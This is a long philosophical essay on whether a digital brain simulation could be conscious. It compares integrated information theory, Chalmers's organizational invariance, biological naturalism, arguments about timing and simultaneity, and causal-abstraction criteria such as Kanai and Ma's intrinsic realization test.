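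Even some of IIT's predictions about people are hard to test by asking them what they experience. According to IIT, a silent neuron contributes to experience if it could have fired. If a drug prevents it from firing, the neuron stops contributing, even if it would have stayed silent anyway. IIT therefore implies, contrary to Maudlin, that blocking inactive parts of a system can change an experience. But if the drug doesn't change the brain's actual activity, it won't change what the person says either.

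### Where IIT and Chalmers disagree

IIT and Chalmers's view both tie experience to how a system's parts affect one another, and would have affected one another in other circumstances. Neither requires living cells. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) allows that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are.

Both views also distinguish between systems that match state for state. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (Hanson and Walker, 2019) discusses feed-forward systems that match integrated ones in this way. A two-digit binary counter is a simple example that is not taken from the paper. Its low digit flips at every step, and its high digit flips whenever the low digit is 1. It cycles through four states, as the two-variable circuit does while u stays at 1.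 But the high digit never affects the low one, so the pair has φs = 0. The counter also fails to implement the circuit's combinatorial-state automaton (CSA), because its digits don't depend on each other in the way the circuit's variables do.

Chalmers's view and IIT differ on which parts can have the required structure. On Chalmers's view, they can be memory locations that a shared processor updates, while under IIT they must be physical units at the single grain with the highest φs. Someone who accepts IIT could therefore still accept a version of organizational invariance, on which any two systems with the same causal structure at that grain have the same experience. They could do so while denying that a simulation has the brain's structure.

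This does not rule out conscious machines with different hardware. Marshall and colleagues plan to analyse a model of a neuromorphic computer, which lacks the bottlenecks of an ordinary one. They think it might have little integration, a rich structure unrelated to the system it simulates, or one that matches that system.

IIT's supporters can also accept much of Chalmers's neuron-replacement series, provided that each chip counts as a proper unit. A chip that was itself a tiny stored-program computer might not count, because it might break up into small complexes even though it sent the right signals to its neighbours. A brain made of such chips might be in the position that Chalmers finds implausible in Joe's case. Even if every chip did count, the supporters would disagree with Chalmers once the demons began to merge, because one demon would then carry influences that had previously passed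 between separate units.

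## How fine must the simulation be, and does its timing matter?

Integrated information theory has a formula for choosing the grain, the level of detail at which a system's parts and states count. Chalmers requires only that the grain be fine enough to determine how behaviour comes about, and he expects that for a brain this means neurons or something larger.

This standard sets a minimum level of detail, but more than one level can meet it. If a description of every neuron is detailed enough, so is a description of every molecule.

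### Too coarse or too fine

An original example using the two-variable circuit, whose next x is y and whose next y is x XOR u, shows both problems. If we look only at y, and only at every second step, the circuit receives two inputs between looks, and y flips only if the second is 1. A lamp with a push button works the same way, so at this grain the circuit and the lamp have the same organization, although nothing in the lamp corresponds to x. If we instead describe the voltage on every wire of an electronic version, a version built from relays has a different organization, even though it follows the same table.

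The same difficulty arises for brains. If we divide a brain into a few large regions, each with a handful of activity levels, a small electronic circuit could match its organization. If we divide it into molecules, perhaps only another brain could, and the principle of organizational invariance would then have little bearing on computers.

We could narrow the choice by looking for causal closure, a property Seth discusses. A level of description is causally closed if interventions at that level determine what happens next at that level, as far as anything does, so that finer details add nothing. Engineers design computers to have this property, which is why programmers can ignore small differences in voltage. Seth doubts that evolution has given brains such a level.

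Even a silicon chip can depend on physical influences that a diagram of its logic gates would leave out. Seth describes work by Adrian Thompson, who used a process modelled on natural selection to configure chips for various tasks. Some of the chips relied on the position of their components relative to the power supply, and others depended on the temperature of the room.

Testing for causal closure can show that a description leaves out information needed to predict later states, but it can't tell us which of several closed descriptions to use. The lamp-like description of the circuit is closed, because knowing x would not improve a prediction of y two steps later. So we still need a reason to think that x matters.

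The choice of grain can reverse the verdict on whether a machine is conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* gives illustrative assessments of current language models in which the probability of consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending partly on how the assessor divides their confidence among five levels of description. These figures are meant to show how sensitive the method is to its assumptions, not to serve as estimates.

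### Can anything else do a neuron's job?

Godfrey-Smith thinks the fine details of brain activity matter. Seth reports Godfrey-Smith's 2016 argument that replacing living parts with silicon would inevitably change how a brain works inside and how the person behaves, because metabolism, electromagnetic fields and precise timing all influence neurons. Godfrey-Smith also emphasizes waves of activity that spread across the brain and involve more than the connections between individual neurons. Campero and colleagues call his position fine-grained functionalism. The name fits because he doubts that a silicon system would do everything a brain does, inside and out, but doesn't claim that two systems could do all the same things and differ in consciousness.

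A functionalist can reply that brains tolerate a lot of variation. A fever, a missed meal or a cup of coffee changes how neurons fire, and the person still has a mind. A replacement would therefore only have to stay within the range that healthy brains cover, not copy every effect of metabolism exactly. The waves arise largely from the activity of neurons, so a good enough model of the neurons should produce them too.

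Godfrey-Smith could answer that all this variation happens among living cells. That is true, and it limits what we can infer from fevers and coffee, but it doesn't show that a system must be made of living cells to fall within the tolerable range.

Rosa Cao's 2022 paper *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* gives an evolutionary reason to expect that neurons would be hard to replace. Evolution builds on what is already there, so a neuron's signalling is entangled with its chemistry and upkeep. A replacement would need to respond to many chemicals, in ways that vary across its surface and depend on its history, and to keep changing its own connections. One of Cao's examples is nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes freely through cell membranes. Seth concludes that a silicon neuron would have to detect it at an infeasible number of locations.

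This problem is serious for a chip in a living brain, but less so for a simulation of a whole brain, where the nitric oxide is simulated too and nothing has to detect a real gas. The defender still can't ignore the chips, because Chalmers's argument that a simulation would be conscious begins by replacing neurons with them. Seth thinks we learn little about our world by imagining replacements that the laws of nature may forbid. Chalmers needs the replacements to be possible under those laws, but he doesn't need us to be able to build them. Cao's examples show that the engineering would be extraordinarily hard, without settling whether the laws of nature rule it out.

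Seth goes further, citing a 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels which found that some spikes may protect a neuron from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. Such a spike both signals to other neurons and helps maintain the cell. More generally, living cells continually rebuild their own parts, and Seth thinks conscious experience is rooted in this work of staying alive. He connects the two through predictive processing, the theory that perception is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. On his account, the brain makes similar guesses about the body to regulate it, and these guesses shape our feelings.

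The spikes that protect a neuron from oxygen compounds are the easier part for a functionalist to explain. A silicon neuron doesn't need this protection, but it must send the same spikes because other neurons react to them. A simulation can include a variable for the cell's chemical condition and make some spikes depend on it.

Such a variable wouldn't make the computer rebuild itself, so it doesn't answer the claim that staying alive is essential to experience. But that claim needs its own support. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel complains that it is often unclear which property of living things computers are supposed to lack, or why it matters. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy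 of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but thinks Seth's ambitious use of predictive processing is probably a mistake.

Seth accepts that implementing the brain's mechanisms "at the right level of granularity" would produce consciousness. He therefore agrees with Chalmers that copying the right organization is enough, but he thinks this organization may include processes that no program can carry out.

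### Influences outside the wiring

In the fly model and CerebroSim, each neuron is a point with a single voltage and affects other neurons only through listed connections. Real neurons also affect one another through electric fields. When a neuron is active, currents in the surrounding fluid create a small field that can make nearby neurons slightly more or less likely to fire, an effect called ephaptic coupling. Campero and colleagues cite an experiment in the cerebellum in which input to one neuron briefly inhibited its neighbours in this way. Dopamine, noradrenaline and nitric oxide also act over wide areas.

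If these influences matter, a network of point neurons has the wrong causal topology. Some arrows are missing, namely those between neurons that have no synapse in common. A programmer can add them. For an electric field, the update rule could become:

v′ = v + dt(−v + RI + kE)/τ

E is the strength of the field at the neuron, which the program calculates from the currents in nearby cells, and k sets how strongly the field affects the neuron. Changing the current in one neuron now changes E for its neighbours, which changes their voltages.

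To simulate diffusing chemicals, a computer needs a value for each small region of the brain. If cubes 10 micrometres wide were fine enough for nitric oxide, a human brain of about 1.2 litres would need 1.2 trillion of them. This is a little over a hundredth of the number of synapses in CerebroSim, so the amount of data needn't be the obstacle.

These additions answer the objection that the model leaves out causes of the brain's activity, but they don't answer someone who thinks that the field itself is conscious. Campero and colleagues describe the view of Johnjoe McFadden, who thinks that experience belongs to the brain's electromagnetic field. He points out that a field is a single thing, whereas neurons are many, and argues that this explains how colours, objects and places come together in one experience. A table of values for E describes such a field but isn't one, much as a simulated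 storm has no wind, so McFadden can deny that the machine is conscious however accurate the table is.

McFadden's argument has a weakness unrelated to computers, which is that an electromagnetic field doesn't stop at the edge of the brain. Being part of one field therefore can't be what separates one person's experience from another's, and McFadden needs some further feature of the field to mark the boundary. If that feature is a pattern of causes, a functionalist will ask why only a field could have it.

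### What noise washes out

Digital computers change state in steps, so even a very detailed simulation of a brain's continuous changes leaves something out. Chalmers replies that we could extend combinatorial-state automata (CSAs) to allow components with continuous values, or replace their steps with differential equations. But he thinks we don't need to, because a program can approximate a continuous process as closely as we like.

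If the brain is chaotic, a tiny difference between it and the simulation can grow until it changes everything that follows, and the two would soon behave differently. Chalmers answers that brains are noisy. If thinking depended on the tenth decimal place of some voltage, random disturbances would constantly disrupt it. The simulation may not do what this brain does on this occasion, but it will do something the brain might have done if the noise had been slightly different.

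Suppose neurons A and B both send signals to C, and A's signal arrives 0.05 ms before B's. A simulation with 0.1 ms steps will put both signals in the same step about half the time, losing their order, and will otherwise put them 0.1 ms apart. Suppose also that each signal raises C's voltage by 1 mV, and that this effect decays with a time constant of 20 ms. By the time B's signal arrives, A's contribution has fallen to 0.9975 mV, so the real total is 1.9975 mV. If both signals fall in the same step, the simulated total is 2 mV. This 0.0025 mV difference affects whether C fires only if C is that close to its threshold. Random fluctuations in a real neuron are usually much larger, so Chalmers's reply works well here.

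Simulating in time steps works less well where the order of spikes matters. Many synapses grow stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. Two spikes in the same step have no order, so the program can't determine which change to make. But if the real spike times vary by more than 0.05 ms, their order was largely random in the brain too, and the program could choose at random.

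Some circuits are more precise. People can detect a difference of about 0.01 ms between a sound's arrival at one ear and at the other, and a simulation with 0.1 ms steps could miss this difference. Campero and colleagues mention smell as another case in which exact spike timing may matter. Programmers can shorten the steps or store the exact time of each spike, so these examples don't defeat Chalmers's argument. But his argument establishes only that some finite precision is enough. Neuroscientists would have to find out how much, and the answer may differ between circuits.

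Campero and colleagues also raise a mathematical difficulty. Pour-El and Richards proved that some differential equations have solutions that no digital computer can compute. Nobody has shown that the brain relies on such an equation, and noise would make it hard for any physical system to do so dependably.

Chalmers's argument is about behaviour, but it can be extended to causal topology because his definition of implementation covers only transitions that a system makes reliably. If noise regularly reverses the order of two spikes, nothing in the brain can reliably depend on that order, so a simulation that ignores it omits no part of the topology.

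### Slowing, pausing and reordering

On a single processor thread, the fly model runs about 300 times slower than a fly, so each 0.1 ms step takes 30 ms to compute. A CSA's rules specify which state follows which, but not how soon, so a slow machine satisfies them as well as a fast one.

Seth objects that the brain depends on precise timing, whereas only the order of steps matters in digital computation. But a simulation can represent durations by counting steps. In the fly model, a signal's 1.8 ms delay is always 18 steps, so all the timing relations among the neurons stay the same however fast the machine runs.

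The simulation's timing relative to the outside world does change. Campero and colleagues discuss Ritchie and Klein's view that correct timing can be part of a computing task. For example, a car's braking system fails if it gives the right answer too late. A slow simulated brain would fail in the same way if it had to control a real body, but not if the program simulated the body and its surroundings at the same slow speed. Timing therefore matters for the mental properties that depend on the environment, which Chalmers already treats separately.

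Pausing is more puzzling. Shiller imagines someone stopping a computation in the middle of an experience and restarting it 1,000 years later, and asks whether the experience would last 1,000 years or the subject would feel nothing in between. If experience depends on causal interaction among parts, the second answer is more natural, since the simulated neurons don't affect one another during the pause. The simulated person wouldn't notice the pause, because every later state would be the same as without it.

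A pause seems to leave the topology intact, because changing a stored voltage during the 1,000-year pause has the same effect on later steps as changing it just before. Operating systems also routinely pause one program to let another run. If two simulated brains take turns on one processor, changing a voltage in one has no effect on the other. The pattern of dependence therefore gives no reason to expect their experiences to blend, a possibility Shiller raises.

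A carefully written program can update the neurons in any order within a step. The fly model would also allow a more drastic rearrangement. Because signals take 18 steps to have an effect, the program could calculate neuron A's next 18 steps, overwriting its voltage at each one, and only then calculate the same 18 steps for neuron B. Neither calculation needs the other neuron's output from those steps. The rearrangement preserves every dependence between A and B and gives exactly the same results.

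But A's voltage at step 9 is gone from memory by the time the program computes B's voltage at step 9, so the memory never contains both. A CSA's state is a complete list of values, and here the memory matches such a list only once every 18 steps. The rearranged program therefore doesn't strictly implement the CSA that advances by 0.1 ms, although it implements one that advances by 1.8 ms. The rearrangement preserves causal topology if that consists only of dependences among parts, but not, at least at the finer grain, if the parts' states must also exist at the same time.

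### Must the parts of an experience occur together?

Bennett (2026), in *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, argues that a common present may be necessary for consciousness. The argument has four premises:

1. An experienced moment has several ingredients, each of which depends on some physical condition.
2. The moment takes up a short window of time.
3. The experience occurs only if, at some instant in that window, all the conditions hold together.
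4. A sequential machine can have only a limited number of contributors active at any instant.

It follows that a machine can't have an experience that needs more contributors active at once than the machine allows. For example, a machine that allows only one at a time can't have an experience that needs two.

Bennett calls the third premise Chord, after notes that sound together. The alternative, Arpeggio, requires only that each condition hold at some point in the window, like notes played one after another. Suppose condition p holds in states a and c, and condition q holds in states b and c. A system that goes from a to b satisfies p and then q, but never both at once, so it meets Arpeggio but not Chord. Bennett proves in general that Chord is the stricter requirement. The proof doesn't show which requirement applies to consciousness, and Bennett presents Chord as a working hypothesis that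 evidence could overturn.

Findings from neuroscience suggest that consciousness needs coordination across the brain. In masking experiments, a second image follows the first so quickly that people sometimes fail to see the first. Local brain activity can be similar whether or not they see it, but when they do, fast rhythms in distant areas briefly synchronize. In deep sleep, the brain's response to a magnetic pulse stays local. The rhythms have cycles of roughly 10 to 30 ms, so synchrony is a matter of milliseconds and doesn't require events to be simultaneous. As with the evidence for integrated information theory, an accurate simulation would show the same pattern, so we can't use these findings to determine whether coordination in simulated time is enough.

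The fourth premise depends on what counts as a contributor. If only neurons whose states the machine is currently updating count, a single core that handles one neuron at a time has far too few. CerebroSim's 11.2 million cores could update about that many neurons at once, though never two on the same core. But if a contributor is a neuron's present state, even a slow machine may qualify, because its memory holds all the voltages at once between steps.

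One of Bennett's own proofs supports the defender. In an earlier version of the paper, which uses the names StrongSync and WeakSync for Chord and Arpeggio, Bennett proves that if each ingredient, once present, stays until the end of the window, there must be an instant when all of them are present. Stored voltages often last in this way. Brains also seem to need lasting ingredients, since most neurons are silent at any given instant.

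A critic could object that stored values are present together without interacting. Bennett's *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* (2026) addresses this by strengthening Chord to require that the ingredients influence each other within the window. That influence can pass through a central hub, so a shared processor doesn't automatically violate the requirement. In the fly model, a signal can travel from one neuron to another and back in 3.6 ms of simulated time. That takes about 1.1 seconds on the slow machine, much longer than the window people usually attribute to a human moment. But Bennett says the window's length depends on the mechanism that keeps the ingredients available. That mechanism also runs 300 times slower in the simulation, so a 20 ms window would become six seconds.

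The rearranged program is harder to defend on these terms, because the voltages of A and B for step 9 are never in memory together. The defender has to say that what matters is simultaneity in simulated time, where two states are simultaneous if they belong to the same update step, no matter when the processor calculated them. A simulated person judging whether a flash and a click happened at the same time would go by simulated time, since nothing in the simulated brain depends on the processor's schedule.

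This view is stricter than Arpeggio. It doesn't let an experience combine a condition that holds at step 1 with another that holds only at step 2, and it also requires the neurons to depend on one another as they do in the brain. Bennett's formalism has a similar idea, layer time, which advances only when something changes at a chosen level of description, so one tick can cover any number of physical steps. Chord still requires the ingredients to overlap in physical time. The theorems give no reason to prefer physical time, and the neuroscience can't provide one, because physical time and the brain's own time advance together in every brain that anyone has tested.

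Bennett also acknowledges that real machines aren't perfectly sequential. Many transistors are active at once even while a processor carries out a single instruction. To apply Chord to a computer, we would have to decide whether the contributors are transistors, memory cells or simulated neurons, which is again a choice of grain.

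## What would show that a computer has the brain's structure in its own right?

People have so far relied largely on competing intuitions to decide whether the parts that count are memory cells, transistors or simulated neurons. Formal tests could replace some of those intuitions. Researchers who study causal models have worked out when a simple model is true of a more complicated system. Kanai and Ma have gone further and proposed a test for when a machine has a brain's organization because of its own workings, regardless of how anyone describes it.

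### When a simple causal model is true of a detailed one

Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which is bad for the heart, and HDL, which is good for it. Adding 20 units of LDL through diet raises the total as much as adding 20 units of HDL, but has the opposite effect on the heart. "Raise total cholesterol by 20" therefore has no definite effect, and a causal model that includes only the total is false. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) uses this to explain why experiments gave conflicting results when doctors treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease. Some experiments found that raising it increased the risk, and others found the opposite.

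We can test a simple model by following the two routes that Geiger and colleagues use to define abstraction: change the detailed system and translate the result, or translate the change and run the simple model. If τ translates states and ω translates interventions, the test requires that, for every allowed intervention i:

τ(what the detailed system does after i) = what the simple model does after ω(i)

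If the two routes always end in the same place, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed system.

A lot depends on which interventions we allow. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example with two variables, a and b. In the first model b copies a, and in the second neither variable affects the other. Suppose experimenters may set only a in the first model, and may set a and b only to the same value together in the second. Setting a to 1 in the first model gives a = 1, b = 1, and so does setting both to 1 in the second. The two models match under every allowed intervention, although the first contains a causal link that the second lacks.

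Beckers and Halpern prevent this by making the translation of states determine the translation of interventions. If a memory cell stands for x, setting the cell has to count as setting x and nothing else. Their strictest version, constructive abstraction, also sorts the detailed variables into separate groups, one for each variable of the simple model and one for the leftovers.

### The test applied to the two-variable circuit

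The nine-instruction program passes this test if cell X stands for x, cell Y stands for y, and we translate only when the program counter is at 0. (This application is original.) Setting either cell at that moment has the same effect as setting its variable in the circuit, as the intervention table showed. But the match is exact only if we exclude two kinds of intervention.

The first is changing the temporary cell T in the middle of a step. T is a leftover, so by Beckers and Halpern's rule, setting it should count as doing nothing to the circuit, but changing T can change the next y. Beckers and Halpern have the same problem with a model that describes an object only by its kinetic and potential energy. Setting the object's mass doesn't determine either energy, so it should count as doing nothing, but it changes both. They solve this by not allowing interventions on the mass alone.

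If we exclude T in the same way, we apply the same standard to computers as to brains. A neuron-by-neuron model of a real brain leaves out the chemicals that cross each synapse, and changing those would affect the next neuron. The model is an abstraction of the brain only if we also exclude interventions on those chemicals.

The second kind is changing the program. In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the match holds only if every allowed intervention also keeps a third variable at 0. Similarly, the circuit matches the machine only if every allowed intervention leaves the instructions unchanged. The circuit is therefore an abstraction only of the machine with this program loaded.

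This kind of test can also hide a difference that matters to critics of simulation. To avoid loops, Geiger and colleagues sometimes give a causal model a separate variable for each moment, so "the register after instruction 2" and "the register after instruction 4" are two variables. Defenders of simulation need the register to count as different parts at different times, and using separate variables assumes this without justifying it. Two registers used for a thousand steps therefore have the same model as a thousand pairs of parts used once each.

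### When the mapping does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a more serious problem in artificial neural networks, which pass lists of numbers through a series of layers. In one task, a network is given two pairs of items and must answer yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. A natural algorithm checks each pair for a match and then compares the two results. To test whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers look for something inside it that might represent whether the first pair matches. They run the network on two different inputs, copy this supposed representation from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes as it should under the algorithm.

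The variable needn't be a single number in the network. An alignment map converts a layer's numbers into an equally long list of new ones, the researchers swap one or more of those, and the map converts the list back. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any such map is acceptable, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under four further assumptions:

- the possible inputs form a finite or countable set
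- every layer keeps enough information to tell all the inputs apart
- every layer has states that lead to each possible output
- the network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.

In effect, the map can use the information in the layer to compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and then supply numbers that make the network produce that output. The network matches the algorithm because the map has carried out the algorithm's computation.

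The experiments show that a computer can learn such maps in practice. In one task, language models had to complete a sentence about two people by naming the one who receives something. With the most flexible maps, an algorithm for this task matched the models perfectly even when the models' connections were random and they couldn't do the task at all. With simple linear maps, the match improved roughly as the models learned the task. The flexible maps also failed when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names they hadn't used to find the maps.

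Geiger and colleagues regard this as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's, because the match survives interventions. It shows that we have only very weak evidence of shared organization if all we know is that the interventions agree on some mapping. It doesn't undermine the match between the circuit and the nine-instruction program, because that mapping only reads one cell for each variable and stays the same at every step, so it can't do the XOR operation for the machine.

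A general criterion still has to specify which mappings are acceptable, and allowing only linear ones isn't enough. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps combine causally unrelated features into a false variable. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that an exact match shows that two models agree under corresponding interventions, but not where each variable is in the detailed system.

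Geiger and colleagues count even strange mappings as implementations, but they say that not all of them explain anything. A good explanation should predict new cases. For example, if a child uses the natural algorithm to compare pairs of shapes and faces, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. This is sensible advice for psychologists, but what counts as a good explanation depends partly on what people want to know, and whether a machine is conscious doesn't depend on that. A theory of consciousness needs a reason, based on the machine itself, for preferring one mapping.

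### Kanai and Ma's criterion

Kanai and Ma try to supply one with a relation they call Intrinsic Causal-Computational Realization (ICCR). It starts from a partition, which sorts a system's physical states into groups, such as all the voltages in a memory cell that count as 1. A partition is intrinsic, meaning that it belongs to the system and not to an observer, if it meets five conditions:

1. **Physical support.** Physical causes inside the system take it from one group to the next.
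2. **Intervention tracking.** Allowed interventions change what happens next in a regular way.
3. **Relabelling invariance.** Renaming the variables makes no difference to the structure.
4. **Individuation by causal role.** States belong to the same group because of what they do, not because of what they mean to someone.
5. **Dynamical closure.** The present group, the input and any intervention together determine the next group, whichever of the group's states the system is in.

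Total cholesterol would fail the fifth condition, because people with the same total can be heading for different outcomes.

To compare two systems, Kanai and Ma also use readouts, which are the parts, or sets of parts, that one can observe. In the circuit these are x, y and the two together. A machine M realizes the organization of a brain B if both have intrinsic partitions and we can pair off their states, inputs, interventions and readouts, one to one, so that everything corresponds. If h pairs each state of the brain with a state of the machine, and Δ gives the next state, then for every state s, and for every input and intervention with its partner:

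h(Δ_B(s)) = Δ_M(h(s))

This is the two-route test with stricter matching. A causal abstraction can ignore most of the detailed system, and many detailed interventions may correspond to a single simple one. ICCR requires the allowed interventions on the brain to match those on the machine one-to-one.

Kanai and Ma add two requirements. The comparison has to include any parts of the body and its surroundings that the organization depends on. The parts that determine what the system would have done under different conditions must also be active during the actual run, which rules out the idle standby copy in Maudlin's Olympia.

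### Systems with the same outputs

Kanai and Ma treat x as the output of the two-variable circuit and compare several systems that can produce the same outputs:

| System | Are its outputs right for every series of inputs? | How would one set y once? | How would one hold y fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two registers with an update mechanism | Yes | Set one register | Hold that register |
| Unfolded circuit, with new parts for each step | Yes, up to a chosen length | Set one part | Set a different part at every step |
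| Lookup table of outputs | Yes | Nothing to set | Nothing to hold |
| Recording of one run | No | Nothing to set | Nothing to hold |

The register machine passes the test. The lookup table lists the output for every possible series of inputs, with 1,024 entries for the tenth step alone. It fails because it has no part that stands for y and affects later values, so no change to the table corresponds to an intervention on y. The table could pass only if its physical parts depended on one another as x and y do, and Kanai and Ma say it would then no longer be a mere table of behaviour. The recording fails for the same reason that a film of the circuit does.

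The unfolded circuit's parts affect one another as the rules prescribe, but the circuit still fails because holding y fixed takes a series of interventions instead of one, so the interventions don't correspond one to one. Kanai and Ma use this to answer the unfolding argument. But their answer works only if lasting parts belong to the organization that matters for consciousness, and they leave that question open.

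### A theorem that follows from its definitions

Kanai and Ma prove that if a conscious property Q depends only on a system's intrinsic causal-computational organization, and system M realizes the organization of system B, then Q(M) = Q(B). This follows because M and B have the same organization and Q depends on nothing else.

Kanai and Ma acknowledge that the theorem "follows almost immediately from the definitions", and that the substantive claims are in the assumption about consciousness and the definition of ICCR. They think the result still shifts the burden of proof, since a critic can no longer dismiss a machine just by calling it a simulation and has to identify some relevant structure that it lacks. That is fair, but anyone who claims that a particular simulation is conscious must likewise show that it satisfies ICCR.

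No machine will match a brain exactly, so they also prove an approximate version. It assumes that a small change in organization changes experience by at most L times as much. If two systems' organizations differ by less than ε, their experiences then differ by less than Lε. Nobody yet knows how to measure either difference. The assumption rules out sudden jumps in consciousness, so it conflicts with integrated information theory, which allows them.

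### Does a stored-program computer pass?

Kanai and Ma allow the registers of their successful machine to be ordinary clock-controlled memory cells, but leave open whether a stored-program computer would pass. We can check this, at least for the small circuit, by using the nine-instruction program as the update mechanism. The analysis below is original.

Suppose first that X always stands for x and Y always stands for y. The program then meets all five conditions if we look only at the start of each update step, but not if we look after every instruction:

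| Condition | At the start of each step | After every instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Physical support | Met | Met |
| Intervention tracking | Met | Not met: setting X has no effect once the program has copied it |
| Relabelling invariance | Met | Met |
| Individuation by causal role | Met | Not met: X changes from the present x to the next x |
| Dynamical closure | Met | Not met: the same contents of X and Y can lead to different ones |

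Closure fails because the next values of X and Y depend on the program counter and the register as well as on X and Y. In the original trace, X and Y stay at 1 and 0 until instruction 3 changes them.

Someone defending the machine can drop the assumption that each variable stays in one cell. At any moment, let x be in whichever place will affect what the present x should affect, and do the same for y:

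| After instruction | x is in | y is in |
|---|---|---|
| Start of step | X | Y |
| 0 (LOAD X) | Register | Y |
| 1 (STORE T) | T | Y |
| 2 (LOAD Y) | T | Register |
| 3 (STORE X) | T | X |
| 4 (LOAD T) | Register | X |
| 5 (XOR U) | X | Register |
| 6 (STORE Y) to 8 | X | Y |

On this reading, the machine is always in exactly one of the circuit's four states. It moves to the next state when it carries out instruction 5, so x and y change together even though the cells X and Y do not. Changing T after instruction 1, which seemed to have no counterpart in the circuit, now counts as setting x. Closure also holds if we count nine instructions as one unit of time. All five conditions can therefore hold even in the middle of a step.

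This depends on letting the register stand for x, then y, then x again, and then the new y within one step. Kanai and Ma's conditions are about groups of physical states rather than places, so they don't forbid it. A critic who wants each variable to have its own part would need to add a condition.

The program even passes the test that the unfolded circuit fails. It always gets the present y from cell Y, so holding that one cell at 0 has the same effect as holding y at 0 in the original circuit. A program that swaps two blocks of memory does worse, because an experimenter would have to hold two cells. One could still define y as "whatever is in the current block", because a pointer physically marks that block, but the same argument would then apply to an unfolded circuit with a counter marking its newest pair of parts. Kanai and Ma therefore need a clearer account of what makes a part persist.

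A brain simulation is also harder to describe partway through a step than the small program. In the circuit, each variable affects only one other, so there is only one place to look for it. A neuron may send signals to thousands of others, and a processor handles them in turn. If an experimenter deletes a stored spike halfway through, only the neurons that the program hasn't reached yet will fail to receive it. This intervention has no counterpart in a model with one variable per neuron, but in a model with a variable for each connection, it is like blocking some branches of the sending neuron's axon.

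The machine also has a finer organization. If we include X, Y, T, the register and the program counter, the small program has up to 144 states instead of four, and these can form an intrinsic partition too. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that one system can have several intrinsic partitions. Their criterion doesn't determine which of these matters for consciousness, and they don't assume that only one can matter.

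### Who decides which interventions count?

The result of this test depends on which interventions count as "admissible", meaning that they must have a counterpart in the other system. If changing the program is admissible, an ordinary brain simulator fails, because altering one instruction can change the rule for every simulated neuron, while the same change in a brain would require altering billions of neurons separately. Kanai and Ma can't easily count those separate alterations as a single intervention, since they refuse to count a coordinated series as one in the case of the unfolded circuit.

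Beckers and Halpern describe the allowed interventions as "the set of interventions that we care about for some reason or other". This is harmless for a model of cholesterol, but if the brain and the simulator match only under the interventions that someone cares about, the match seems to depend on that person's interpretation. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) similarly objects that Kanai's approach only moves the abstraction from labels to causal structure, since systems with different physical make-up can share the same causal profile. But the view is meant to allow this, so the objection counts against it only if there is separate evidence that physical make-up matters.

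Using the model to choose the interventions would make the test circular. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) shows that if we use a model's own notion of intervention to decide which actions count as interventions, any model that correctly describes the undisturbed system also passes as a correct account of interventions. A defender of simulation therefore can't exclude blocking the register just because the result doesn't look like an intervention on any single simulated neuron. We have to describe the allowed actions in physical terms before we check whether the model predicts their effects.

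The best reply to the objection that a computer's causal structure is only a matter of interpretation is in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, the companion paper by Ma and Kanai. They distinguish the choice of labels from the choice of boundaries, variables and interventions. The machine behaves the same whether a voltage is called "1" or "0", but a choice of variables and interventions leads to predictions that may be false. For example, if X stands for x throughout the step, changing X after instruction 1 should affect the next y. It doesn't, so the claim that X stands for x throughout the step is wrong.

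This shows that the choice isn't arbitrary in the way that labels are. But more than one choice can pass. Ma and Kanai accept that setting the boundary and the interventions takes theoretical input, and three possible rules show how much depends on it:

- If every physical change is admissible, the simulator fails, but so does a network with one silicon chip per neuron, because changing a transistor inside a chip may have no single partner in a neuron.
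- If only changes to the neurons' states and signals are admissible, the simulator can pass at the start of each update step. The rule also excludes changes to a real brain's oxygen supply.
- If blocking a physical route for a whole step is admissible too, the network of chips can still pass, because each wire carries one connection. The simulator fails, because blocking a shared register stops many connections at once.

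Few functionalists would accept the first rule, because under it almost any change of material would be a change of organization. The other two rules both lead to true predictions about the simulator, so we can't choose between them by experimenting on the machine. We would need a reason to think that experience does or doesn't depend on having separate physical routes.
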